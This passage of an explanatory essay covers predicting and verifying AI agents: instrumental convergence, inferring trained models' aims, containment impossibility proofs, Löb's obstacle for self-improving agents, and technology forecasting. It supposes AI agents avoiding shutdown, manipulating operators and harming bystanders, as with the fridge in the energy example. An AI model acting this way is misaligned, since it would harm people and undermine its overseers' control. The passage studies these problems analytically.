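where R is the model's actual result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R_c the result it would get by using its abilities fully. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate ruler. If random choices would give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities 17.5 cm, and it manages 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

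Most of the models tested in spring 2025 were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging them to try harder in the prompt helped only a little. These models are now old, but the distinction between having an ability and using it still matters for predicting outcomes, because an agent that passes a test of its abilities may not use them when the same work is part of a larger job.

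### Means that serve many aims

Sometimes we can predict what means an agent will use without knowing its aim. Imagine that a stranger gets off a train in a small town. She may be planning to open a bakery, write a novel or look for her brother, and the townspeople think these equally likely. The chance that she will look for somewhere to sleep is

P(m) = Σ P(g) × P(m | g)

where m is the means and the sum runs over her possible aims g. If she would look for a bed with probability 95, 90 and 95 per cent under the three aims, the total is about 93 per cent. The townspeople can be nearly certain that she will look for a bed, though they would be right about her aim only one time in three.

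Writers on AI alignment call this instrumental convergence. In Arbital's example, someone who found superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that they were there to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. With AI, the worry is about means that would help with a great many aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off.

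Predicting that an agent will seek money is more specific than predicting that it will get what it wants, but less specific than predicting a particular action. We still can't tell whether it will earn, borrow or steal the money. The prediction also depends on how ambitious the agent is. An agent that wants only to finish today's crossword has little use for a fortune, and an agent with a large aim may still be unwilling to take extreme measures to achieve it.

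MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result. If an agent can affect its target only through an intermediate state, it will appear at least as strongly directed at the intermediate state as at the target. For example, if a saver can get a house only by building up a deposit, her behaviour will show at least as much interest in the deposit as in the house. This helps an observer who can't wait years to see what an agent is working towards, but the observer may not be able to tell whether the agent wants the intermediate state for its own sake.

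### Is it circular to appeal to an agent's aims?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that a system can predict the results of its own deliberation, also deny that we can establish that a system is safe by appealing to its utility function, a formal statement of what it wants. They consider three views of what a utility function is:

- It summarises what the system does. Rabbits want carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. On this view, to know that a system doesn't want to hurt people, we must already know that it doesn't tend to hurt them.
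- The system learns it in training. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like red, and may start painting the floor if it gets hold of some paint. To find out what it has learned, we seem to need a prediction of what it will do.
- Engineers build it in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a function would solve the prediction problem, but they call it a technological fantasy, because the most promising systems acquire their behaviour through training.

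Predicting an agent's behaviour from aims inferred from its behaviour is circular only if the inference has to include the behaviour being predicted. A naturalist who has watched rabbits eat carrots for a year can infer that they like carrots and predict that they will eat the ones she puts out tomorrow. She may be wrong, but her argument isn't circular. Arbital recommends the same kind of inference. If we can compactly describe the consequences of an agent's past actions, we can guess that those consequences are its goal and expect similar ones in future. We can also test the guess on situations we didn't use to form it.

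This reply answers the charge of circularity but doesn't solve the problem of the robot with the paint. "It likes red" and "it wants to solve the maze" fit everything the robot did in training equally well, so we need to know how far we can generalise from what we have seen an agent do. The third view also concedes too much, because even if we knew exactly what an agent wanted, we could predict the outcome only if we also knew that the agent was competent and that the outcome was within its reach.

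### How well we can identify the aims of trained models

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far an agent's past behaviour lets us predict what it will do in new conditions. They assume, in the forecaster's favour, that she knows what the agent wants, that the agent always chooses what it believes is best, and that it has learned the true effects of every choice in its original environment.

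In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of how the disease works, both of which fit all of the original data. From their equations, one can calculate how many of the new patients each treatment would help:

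| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Second model | 2 in 5 | 4 in 5 |

The AI will choose A if it has learned the first model and B if it has learned the second. Its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned. One of these choices would be a mistake, so the patients might do badly in the new conditions even though the AI wants them to get well and was competent in the old ones.

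Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases the forecaster can rule out some choices, especially if the new conditions were already common in the original data. If the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, the forecaster can't rule out any choice. Her task is also harder if the agent has learned to pursue something merely correlated with the aim she has in mind. She can still narrow down its choices if she knows how closely the two are related, but not as far.

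These results apply to a forecaster who sees only the agent's behaviour. A researcher who can look inside the system may do better. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They asked it to move through simple grids to a goal square, and trained separate programs to read its internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map.

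When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it got the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

The model may have collected the key only because it had learned that keys are usually worth having. Since a key is useful for many purposes, an observer could have wrongly inferred that the model had a plan for it. Arghal and colleagues say there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. Identifying the aims of a large model at work in an office will probably be harder than explaining why a small model picks up a key on a grid that researchers can see in full.

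### What an aim leaves open

Even someone who knew the model's aim perfectly could not have worked out from its instructions whether it would arrive at the goal square with the useless key, though they could have predicted that it would get there.

Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to cut the energy bill of its office building, and describes the building with twenty yes-or-no features. The aim settles three of them: the bill is lower than last year's, the heating is off at night, and the lights are off in empty rooms. It leaves open the other seventeen, including whether the vaccines in the ground-floor clinic are still cold, whether the fire doors are shut, and whether the night cleaners still have hot water.

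There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of the twenty features. The aim rules out seven-eighths of them, which leaves

2¹⁷ = 131,072

A forecaster who was right about the agent's aim, its competence and what was within its reach could correctly predict a lower bill without knowing which of these 131,072 combinations would occur.

They are not all equally likely. Most features will probably stay as they were, because nothing the agent does will affect them. But even if each of the seventeen has a 95 per cent chance of staying the same, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is only 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent. Some features are also more likely to change than others. The clinic's fridge uses electricity, so an agent that cares only about the bill has a reason to turn it off. An inventive agent may also find savings that affect features the firm thought were safe.

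The firm could add to its instructions. Saying that the vaccines must stay cold would halve the number of combinations, and settling all seventeen features would leave only one. But the firm can settle only the features on its list.

Short instructions work between people because people roughly know each other's other aims. A firm can tell a human caretaker to cut the energy bill without mentioning vaccines, and he won't turn off the fridge they are kept in. He has many other aims, such as not harming patients and not losing his job, and the firm knows roughly what they are. All his aims together determine far more features of the outcome than his instructions do. To predict an AI agent equally well, the firm would have to know the agent's other aims too, and there is no reliable way to find them out.

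The features left open may matter most to people who had no say in the instructions. The economist Anton Korinek distinguishes whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals from how it affects everyone else. The firm might be pleased with its agent even if the clinic's patients were much worse off.

### Chaos and what is within reach

Some outcomes are out of reach however capable the agent is. The weather, for example, is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast soon become large ones. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that detailed weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Quantum physics ultimately limits how accurate measurements can be, and no amount of intelligence can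 remove that limit.

So we can be sceptical of any plan that depends on a long chain of exact predictions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of an AI in a sealed box that says something to its operator. The remark slightly changes the operator's tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a sequence of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No agent could plan this sequence, because at some point the outcome would depend on something chaotic.

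But chaos doesn't always prevent an agent from reaching an outcome. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back. A machine could still beat a human by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

An agent can also keep adjusting its actions. AI Impacts points out that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but would have to change what they do every day as new errors grow. Chaos therefore limits an agent less if it can watch what happens and respond than if it has to act once and then wait.

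Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make people harder to manipulate. How much harder is an open question, because a person's behaviour can be predictable in some respects and not in others. Manipulation also may not require long-range prediction. A salesman who can keep talking to a customer doesn't need to know days in advance what she will be thinking.

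The agent in charge of the energy bill is in a similar position. In October, it can't know how cold 14 January will be. A heating schedule fixed in October for the whole winter would waste fuel on mild days and leave people cold on others, but an agent that can read a thermometer every hour can keep the bill down in any weather. The firm can then predict a lower bill with some confidence, though neither the firm nor the agent can know in advance when the heating will be on.

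## What can be proved about an agent whose actions are unknown

The firm's confidence that its energy bill will fall rests on evidence about the agent, and evidence can be misleading. An engineer with the agent's code might instead hope to prove, for example, that the agent will never switch off the clinic's fridge, whatever heating schedule it comes up with. Although no single method can produce such proofs for every program, engineers can prove a good deal about particular programs without knowing what they will do. Some researchers have tried to work out how an AI system could do the same for a successor more capable than itself.

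### Why no checker works for every program

The halting problem is to determine, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. If an engineer had such a procedure, she could use it to write a program, Contrary, that takes the code of any program and predicts whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary then runs for ever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs for ever". When Contrary receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the procedure is wrong about at least one program. The circuit that always lights the bulb that wasn't predicted works in the same way.

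Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to argue that nobody can build a perfect safety checker for superintelligent machines. The core of their proof is short:

1. Suppose that a checker can correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
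3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, goes on to do something harmful.
4. The new program harms people exactly if T stops.
5. So the checker's verdict on the new program reveals whether T stops.
6. No procedure can determine this for every T and I, so there is no such checker.

For example, T might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To find out whether the combined program is safe, the checker would have to settle this conjecture. It would also have to settle every other conjecture that a computer could refute by finding a counterexample.

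The proof is correct, and its result is a special case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A checker for programs that print the word "hello" would therefore fail for the same reason as a checker for harmful ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues also maintain that a checker would have to simulate the program it examines. That doesn't follow, since an engineer can prove, without simulating any deliveries, that the delivery program never passes the school.

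### From all programs to one superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input. They infer that checking the machine is as hard as checking all programs at once.

We can prove things about a fixed program that runs whatever code it receives, even though no procedure can predict its behaviour for every input. Suppose that a website lets visitors run any program they type in. Nobody has a general method for telling which of these programs will stop. But if the programs can act only through the site's own code, and that code has no instruction for deleting files, an engineer can prove that no visitor's program will delete a file. She needs to examine only the site's code, which stays the same whatever the visitors write.

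The theorem also depends heavily on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. By this definition, a guard who never lets a harmful plan through still fails to contain the machine if he sometimes stops a harmless plan because he can't tell that it is harmless. So the theorem rules out a perfect filter but not a cautious one, like the safety predictor whose only outputs are "proved safe" and "not proved". For a very inventive machine, such a filter might block many good plans, because the best ones might be the hardest to check.

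The claim became more modest over time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, concluded that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract restricts this to "total containment", and the published article adds that, at best, we can make the error rate as small as we like but never zero. Even that is too pessimistic if "error" means passing a harmful program, because a cautious checker never does this as long as its proofs are sound and their premises true.

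Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of theorems of this kind and conclude that we can get probabilistic guarantees of safety but not complete ones. Their reasons are that deductive systems have limits and that we don't know the axioms of the physical world. The first reason doesn't rule out a complete guarantee for a particular program, which may be easy to check. The second is much stronger, because any proof that a machine will not harm people needs premises about how people and the rest of the world respond to it.

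### Checking one program at a time

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied soon after the article appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what this program will do, although no procedure can do the same for all programs. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers routinely reason about particular programs, and specialists in formal verification, who prove mathematically that software meets its specification, have done so for an operating system.

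Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They accept that verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that it can't help with a superintelligence, which would have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input, and be written in a language that can express any program. The point about language is weak, since a program that prints one line can be written in such a language too. The point about sensors and the world is better, because the designers of a train-scheduling program know what its input, a timetable, can contain.

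CSER answers that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs, and that a system without this ability could still outdo people at everything they normally face. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program step by step. We don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

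The busy beaver puzzle shows how far one can get by analysing programs one at a time, and how quickly this becomes difficult. Among very simple programs that have a given number of internal states and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on a blank tape. The best five-state program known leaves 4,098 marks and takes 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021, nobody knew whether another five-state program could leave more marks, because about forty of them seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved that they did. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the question in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. For six states, the record in the 2021 article was already more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ marks.

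Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligence must be harder to check than these programs because it would be vastly larger, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. An accounting program may have a million lines and be fairly easy to verify because its programmers divided it into parts that people can understand separately, whereas nobody designed the troublesome five-state programs to be understood.

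Today's most capable AI systems are closer to the busy beavers in this respect, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from code written in a form suited to proof. CSER is right that the theorem doesn't rule out building a powerful system that we can check, but it gives no design for one. It also warns that the consequences of a complex program may be very hard to predict in practice, even if predictable in principle.

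### Approving every action without naming one

An AI system that rewrites its own code faces a harder form of the engineer's problem. It has to decide whether to create a more capable successor even though, by Vinge's principle, it can't predict exactly what that successor will do. This is the problem of Vingean reflection. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* applies it more generally. For example, a chess program deciding whether to think for another minute can't predict what it will think, but it should believe that the extra thought will be directed at winning.

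An agent can avoid the problem by working out every future decision in advance, which game theorists call backward induction. It starts with the last decision it might face, finds the best choice in every possible situation, and works back to the present. If the agent takes one of ten possible readings every hour, it has to prepare for 10²⁴ sequences of readings in a single day. The method also doesn't address the case of an agent building a better thinker, because an agent that can already work out all its successor's best choices doesn't need a successor that thinks better.

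Arbital's alternative is to mention a successor's actions only "inside of quantifiers", the logical words "every" and "some". Instead of predicting that on a cold morning the successor will turn on the second boiler, and showing that this is safe, the first agent tries to prove

∀o ∀a (the successor does a after observing o → a is safe after o)

which means that whatever the successor observes, and whatever it then does, the action will be safe. The formula covers actions that nobody has thought of, as long as they are among the actions over which "every a" ranges. To prove it, the agent examines how the successor chooses. If the code rejects every plan that fails a certain test, then any plan it carries out has passed the test.

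Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, built a mathematical model of such an agent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, for each thing it might observe. A clever component, the suggester, proposes an alternative and must supply a proof that it has at least as much expected value as the default. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the default. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because the verifier should reject any bad suggestion. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

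Now suppose that the agent wants to replace itself with a successor of the same design. Let π(o) be the action that the successor takes after observing o, f(o) its default action, and V(o, a) the value of doing a after observing o. The first agent has to prove

∀o V(o, π(o)) ≥ V(o, f(o))

so that the successor never does worse than its own default. Here π(o) stands for an action that the first agent doesn't know.

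This is enough to justify a rewrite, as an example with numbers shows. Suppose that tomorrow will be cold with probability 0.5 and mild with probability 0.49. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, something interferes with the machine, and its program no longer determines what it does. Fallenstein and Soares include this last possibility because a real agent is a physical object that others can tamper with. On a scale from 0 to 1, the successor's default heating schedule is worth 0.5 on a cold day and 0.75 on a mild one, and interference is worth 0. The successor is then worth at least

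0.5 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.6175

If the old default is worth 0.6, the agent should approve the rewrite without having to know which schedule its successor will choose.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The remaining task is to prove that the successor never does worse than its default. Engineers looking at the design would reason as follows:

1. The successor departs from its default only if the verifier has accepted a proof that the new action is at least as good.
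2. The proof uses a certain formal system, T, such as the standard axioms of set theory.
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So whenever the successor departs from its default, the new action is at least as good.

If the first agent also reasons in T, it can prove the first two steps by inspecting the successor's code. It gets stuck at the third. If we write □φ for "T proves φ", then the agent needs to prove in T that

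□φ → φ

for every statement φ on which its successor might act. In this formal sense, it has to trust its own system. The mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system such as T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. So the agent can trust its successor's proof that a plan is good only if it can prove for itself that the plan is good. That defeats the purpose of having a cleverer successor.

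Löb's theorem is surprising, but we can follow the proof with an example. Let G be "the new boiler plan is safe", and suppose that T proves □G → G. Using a method due to Kurt Gödel, we can construct a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves S, then G". Then:

1. Suppose that T proves S. Since anyone can check a proof mechanically, T also proves that it proves S.
2. Combining "if T proves S, then G" with "T proves S", T proves G.
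3. So if T proves S, it proves G. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves □S → □G.
4. By assumption, T also proves □G → G. Therefore it proves □S → G.
5. But □S → G is just what S amounts to. So T proves S.
6. By step 2, T proves G.

This argument uses no facts about the boiler, so the same reasoning would "prove" that a dangerous plan is safe. If G is an absurdity such as 0 = 1, then □G → G means that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

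Fallenstein and Soares show that if we added the missing trust to T as an axiom to get round the theorem, the agent could prove, for every observation, that every possible action is at least as good as the default. Having "proved" that its default is the worst action available, it would accept anything the suggester proposed.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the problem rests on a mistaken idea of trust. If agent A believes that a logic L is sound, it can rely on whatever agent B proves in L. This belief is about L and doesn't have to be a theorem of L. A reader replied that A's logic is then L together with the belief that L is sound, and that A still can't trust an agent with the same logic as itself. The essay's author answered that B needs only L to do its work. This is right if B's work is a task like heating a building. But if B has to approve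 its own successor, it needs to believe that the successor's logic is sound, so L is no longer enough for B, and A has to trust more than L.

### Too much trust and endless delay

Fallenstein and Soares also describe what can go wrong if an agent trusts its successors completely. In their example, an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that somebody will press it later. Either way, somebody will press the button, so it is fine to wait. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

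This is called the procrastination paradox. It doesn't depend much on formal logic. Many people have put off writing a letter for similar reasons, each time relying on a later self who will rely on a later self in turn. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory avoids this because it can't prove that its successor's proofs are true, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. The obstacle is useful here, so any remedy has to let the agent trust its successor enough to approve sensible rewrites, but not so much that it can wait for ever.

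The simplest remedy gives each agent a slightly stronger formal system than its successor's. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the last agent has only T₀ and can't use this argument to approve a successor. Each successor also reasons in a weaker system than the agent before it, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

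Fallenstein and Soares find a second remedy more promising. It uses an infinite series of sound systems, each of which trusts the next only on statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ for each value of ℓ. One example is "for every time ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world by ℓ". The trust doesn't cover the goal of having somebody press a button, because that goal has the form "there is a time at which somebody presses it".

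This directly covers prohibitions, but not the ordinary aim of doing as well as possible. Fallenstein and Soares include that aim by making later results count for less. If each day counts half as much as the day before, everything after the tenth day makes up less than a thousandth of the total, so an agent can compare two plans over longer and longer finite periods. The comparison becomes a claim about every such period, which has the required form. However, an agent of this kind cares very little about the distant future.

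Willard's *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* shows that some weaker systems can verify certain forms of their own consistency if they lack the assumption that any two numbers have a product. They still can't prove the standard version of □φ → φ, which an agent needs in order to trust its successor.

### What remains difficult

Researchers had found designs that avoided both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox by the time of a later MIRI workshop. One, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself about later decisions but not about the present one. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented it in HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, so that a self-modifying system could use this reasoning repeatedly.

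*Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from the workshop, explains why the participants were still dissatisfied. In one example, an agent proves a difficult theorem, runs short of memory and writes the result in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry. It knows that it proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true without trusting its own proofs, which Löb's theorem prevents. So it has to prove the theorem again, whereas a mathematician would just believe her notes.

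In another example, an agent facing a hard decision sees that an exact copy of itself has already made it. The agent would save a lot of work by doing what the copy did, but none of the available designs allowed this. A reader of the notes objected that an agent should not be able to do this, because if somebody told it that it was about to take a certain action, it might infer that the action must be safe and take it. The notes now require that the copy reached the decision by its own reasoning, or belongs to a chain of imitators that begins with one who did. This condition seems right, and it would also rule out the endless delay over the button, where no agent in the chain ever does the work.

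The notes also mention agents that want to destroy themselves. If an agent may do only what is provably safe and can't prove that its future self will be safe, shutting down may be the only option it can justify. Some agents avoid this by rewriting themselves slightly at every step, since they can trust a modified version of themselves but not an identical one.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

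An agent could rely on probabilities instead of proofs, just as people usually trust their notes, colleagues and future selves without being certain of them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents a probabilistic approach by Paul Christiano. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is a procedure for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The central requirement is that no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if one in ten decimal digits of π is a 7 and no fast method can find a pattern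 in where the 7s appear, the price of "this distant digit is a 7" should approach ten cents. If it stayed at twenty cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling tickets.

For Vingean reflection, the most relevant result is that such a reasoner comes to trust its own later beliefs. In simplified form,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) ≥ p) ≳ p

so if it learns that it will later think φ at least 90 per cent likely, it should already think φ about that likely now. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the trust is approximate and the reasoner does not have to prove that its later beliefs are true.

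The result describes only what happens in the long run and sets no useful bound on how long that takes, but an agent may have to decide about a dangerous rewrite early on. It also covers only beliefs, so an agent could be right to trust its successor's opinions about mathematics and still not know whether the successor will use them for good ends.

### Rewrites that carry their own proofs

Fallenstein and Soares's separation of a clever suggester from a simple verifier has since become much more practical. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), the computer scientist Nada Amin proposes it for programs that modify themselves while running. Such programs have a bad reputation because a change to the rules by which a program runs can invalidate everything engineers had proved about it. Amin thinks the situation has changed because proof-checking software now works on large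 projects and language models can propose changes together with the proofs.

In her scheme, any person or program can propose a change, including an untrusted language model. Each change must come with evidence that it satisfies a stated policy. A small trusted program, the gate, checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the change.

Her main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In this case, the programs it runs can change its rules. In its language, (+ 1 2) means "add 1 and 2" and gives 3. Someone proposes that a number in first place should mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The policy requires every change to be a conservative extension, meaning it may add behaviour but must not change existing results. The proposal includes a proof that it meets this requirement, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and the gate accepts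 it. Another proposal would double every numerical result. (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so the change is not a conservative extension, no proof exists, and the gate rejects it.

The guarantee holds even when a model proposes a change that no programmer would have thought of. If the gate admits the change, the existing results are still safe. The scheme is a small working example of proving something about every action without specifying any of them. It also avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem at the first level, because the engineers trust the gate and the system doesn't have to prove that the gate is sound.

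The problem can return when the system changes the gate. In Amin's design, the policy at one level can change, but only through a gate one level up. An engineer then has to trust the upper gate and, if that can change too, the one above it. However many levels there are, the guarantee rests on something the system has not itself justified. Amin lists two related open questions: how to develop a theory of such repeated self-reference, and which systems and gates can't work together at all.

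A policy of keeping old results unchanged also suits an interpreter better than a trained neural network. When developers train a network further, they want it to correct many of its old answers. They would need a policy that allows these corrections but excludes harmful changes, and for most tasks nobody knows how to write one that a gate could check.

### What the proofs take for granted

All the results about successors apply to agents with a precisely specified design. Fallenstein and Soares's agent departs from its default only when it has a valid proof, but a trained model has no such rule unless engineers build one around it. Fallenstein and Soares accept, in the work that MIRI's *New report* describes, that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

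The results also require a known goal. The agent in the model has an exact definition of the value of every action after every observation, though it may not be able to calculate that value. A firm that can't list everything it wants from its building can't supply such a definition.

The agent also needs a correct description of the world, which the same definition has to contain. Without one, a valid proof may be no more useful than the householder's proof that the locksmith would not break her lock. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example of what a description can omit. Two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program came up with a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio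 to pick up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. An engineer who had proved from a description of only those features that the circuit could produce a signal only by oscillating would have been wrong about the real circuit.

Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about code but a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment. The engineer who wants to protect the vaccines can therefore expect logic to help most with claims about the agent's program. She may be able to prove that it will never send the fridge a command to switch off. But that proof would still be valid if the agent saved electricity by turning off the ventilation in the fridge's room, which could make the fridge overheat and fail.

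## How well discoveries and AI behaviour have been forecast

An engineer who can't prove how an AI agent will behave can still check how well people have forecast discoveries and AI behaviour in the past. Popper's argument is compatible with predicting that discoveries will come without saying what they will be, and some forecasters have done this well. They have predicted rates, such as how fast a technology gets cheaper, and have known roughly how large their errors were likely to be. Forecasts of what scientists will find, or of how an AI system will carry out a task, have a shorter and less impressive record.

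### Costs that fall at a steady rate

In 1956 solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity, in 2013 dollars. By 2013 they cost 82 cents per watt. A forecaster in between could not have described the improvements still to come, but she could have extended the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this method on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer:

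1. Choose a technology and a past year, and look only at costs up to that year.
2. Work out the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years.
3. Assume that this trend continues, and forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead.
4. Compare the forecasts with what happened.

This produced 6,391 forecasts. The underlying model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost and μ is the trend, then

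y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

The noise stands for everything else that affects the cost in a given year, and its effects accumulate. If the forecaster uses m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, her expected squared error, in units of the squared yearly noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulating noise, and the τ²/m term from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the result is 2.4 for one year ahead and 200 for twenty years ahead, so the typical error, which is the square root, grows about ninefold. The real squared errors were about twice as large as these values, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, their model matched the errors well across the whole range.

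A forecaster can therefore attach a margin of error to her forecast. Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar panels imply a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with roughly two chances in three that the price will be between 5 and 42 cents. That range is wide, but an energy company could plan with it. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 per cent.

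The test somewhat favoured the method, because a forecaster at the start of the record would not have known which technologies to exclude. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They also found that beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied. Still, experts can do much worse than this method, as they did when their forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

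The method also needs several years of price data, so it works only for things people already make. Nobody could have used it in 1900 to forecast that there would be solar panels.

### How often new things turn up

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, looked for regularities in novelty itself. They studied words in texts, songs that people played online, edits to Wikipedia and the tags that people attach to photographs and web pages. A novelty was, for example, the first appearance of a word in a text or the first time a listener played a song. In all four cases, the number of different items D grew with the length N of the record approximately as

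D ∝ N^β, with β less than 1

so novelties kept coming, but at a falling rate.

Tria and colleagues explain this with an urn of coloured balls. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ more of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colours that are new to the urn. These represent the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything one step away from what already exists. If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of colours drawn after N draws grows like N^(ν/ρ). With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, it grows like the square root of N, so seeing twice as many colours takes four times as many draws.

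The urn gives the rate of novelties but not what they are, since its colours are only placeholders. The data do contain some clues about content. For instance, songs by the same artist cluster together more than they would by chance. But content can become harder to predict while the rate remains regular. A later paper, *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018), points out that a child's hundredth word is much harder to predict than her first, because each word she learns opens the way to others.

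These novelties were also mostly new only to particular people. A song that one listener discovers today may be fifty years old and familiar to her friends. The regularity is therefore weaker evidence about scientific discoveries, which are new to everyone. Tria and colleagues suggest that their model might extend to innovation in general, but they tested it only on these everyday cases.

### AI capabilities

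Forecasters of AI also mostly predict rates and scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025:

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts set the baseline of 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
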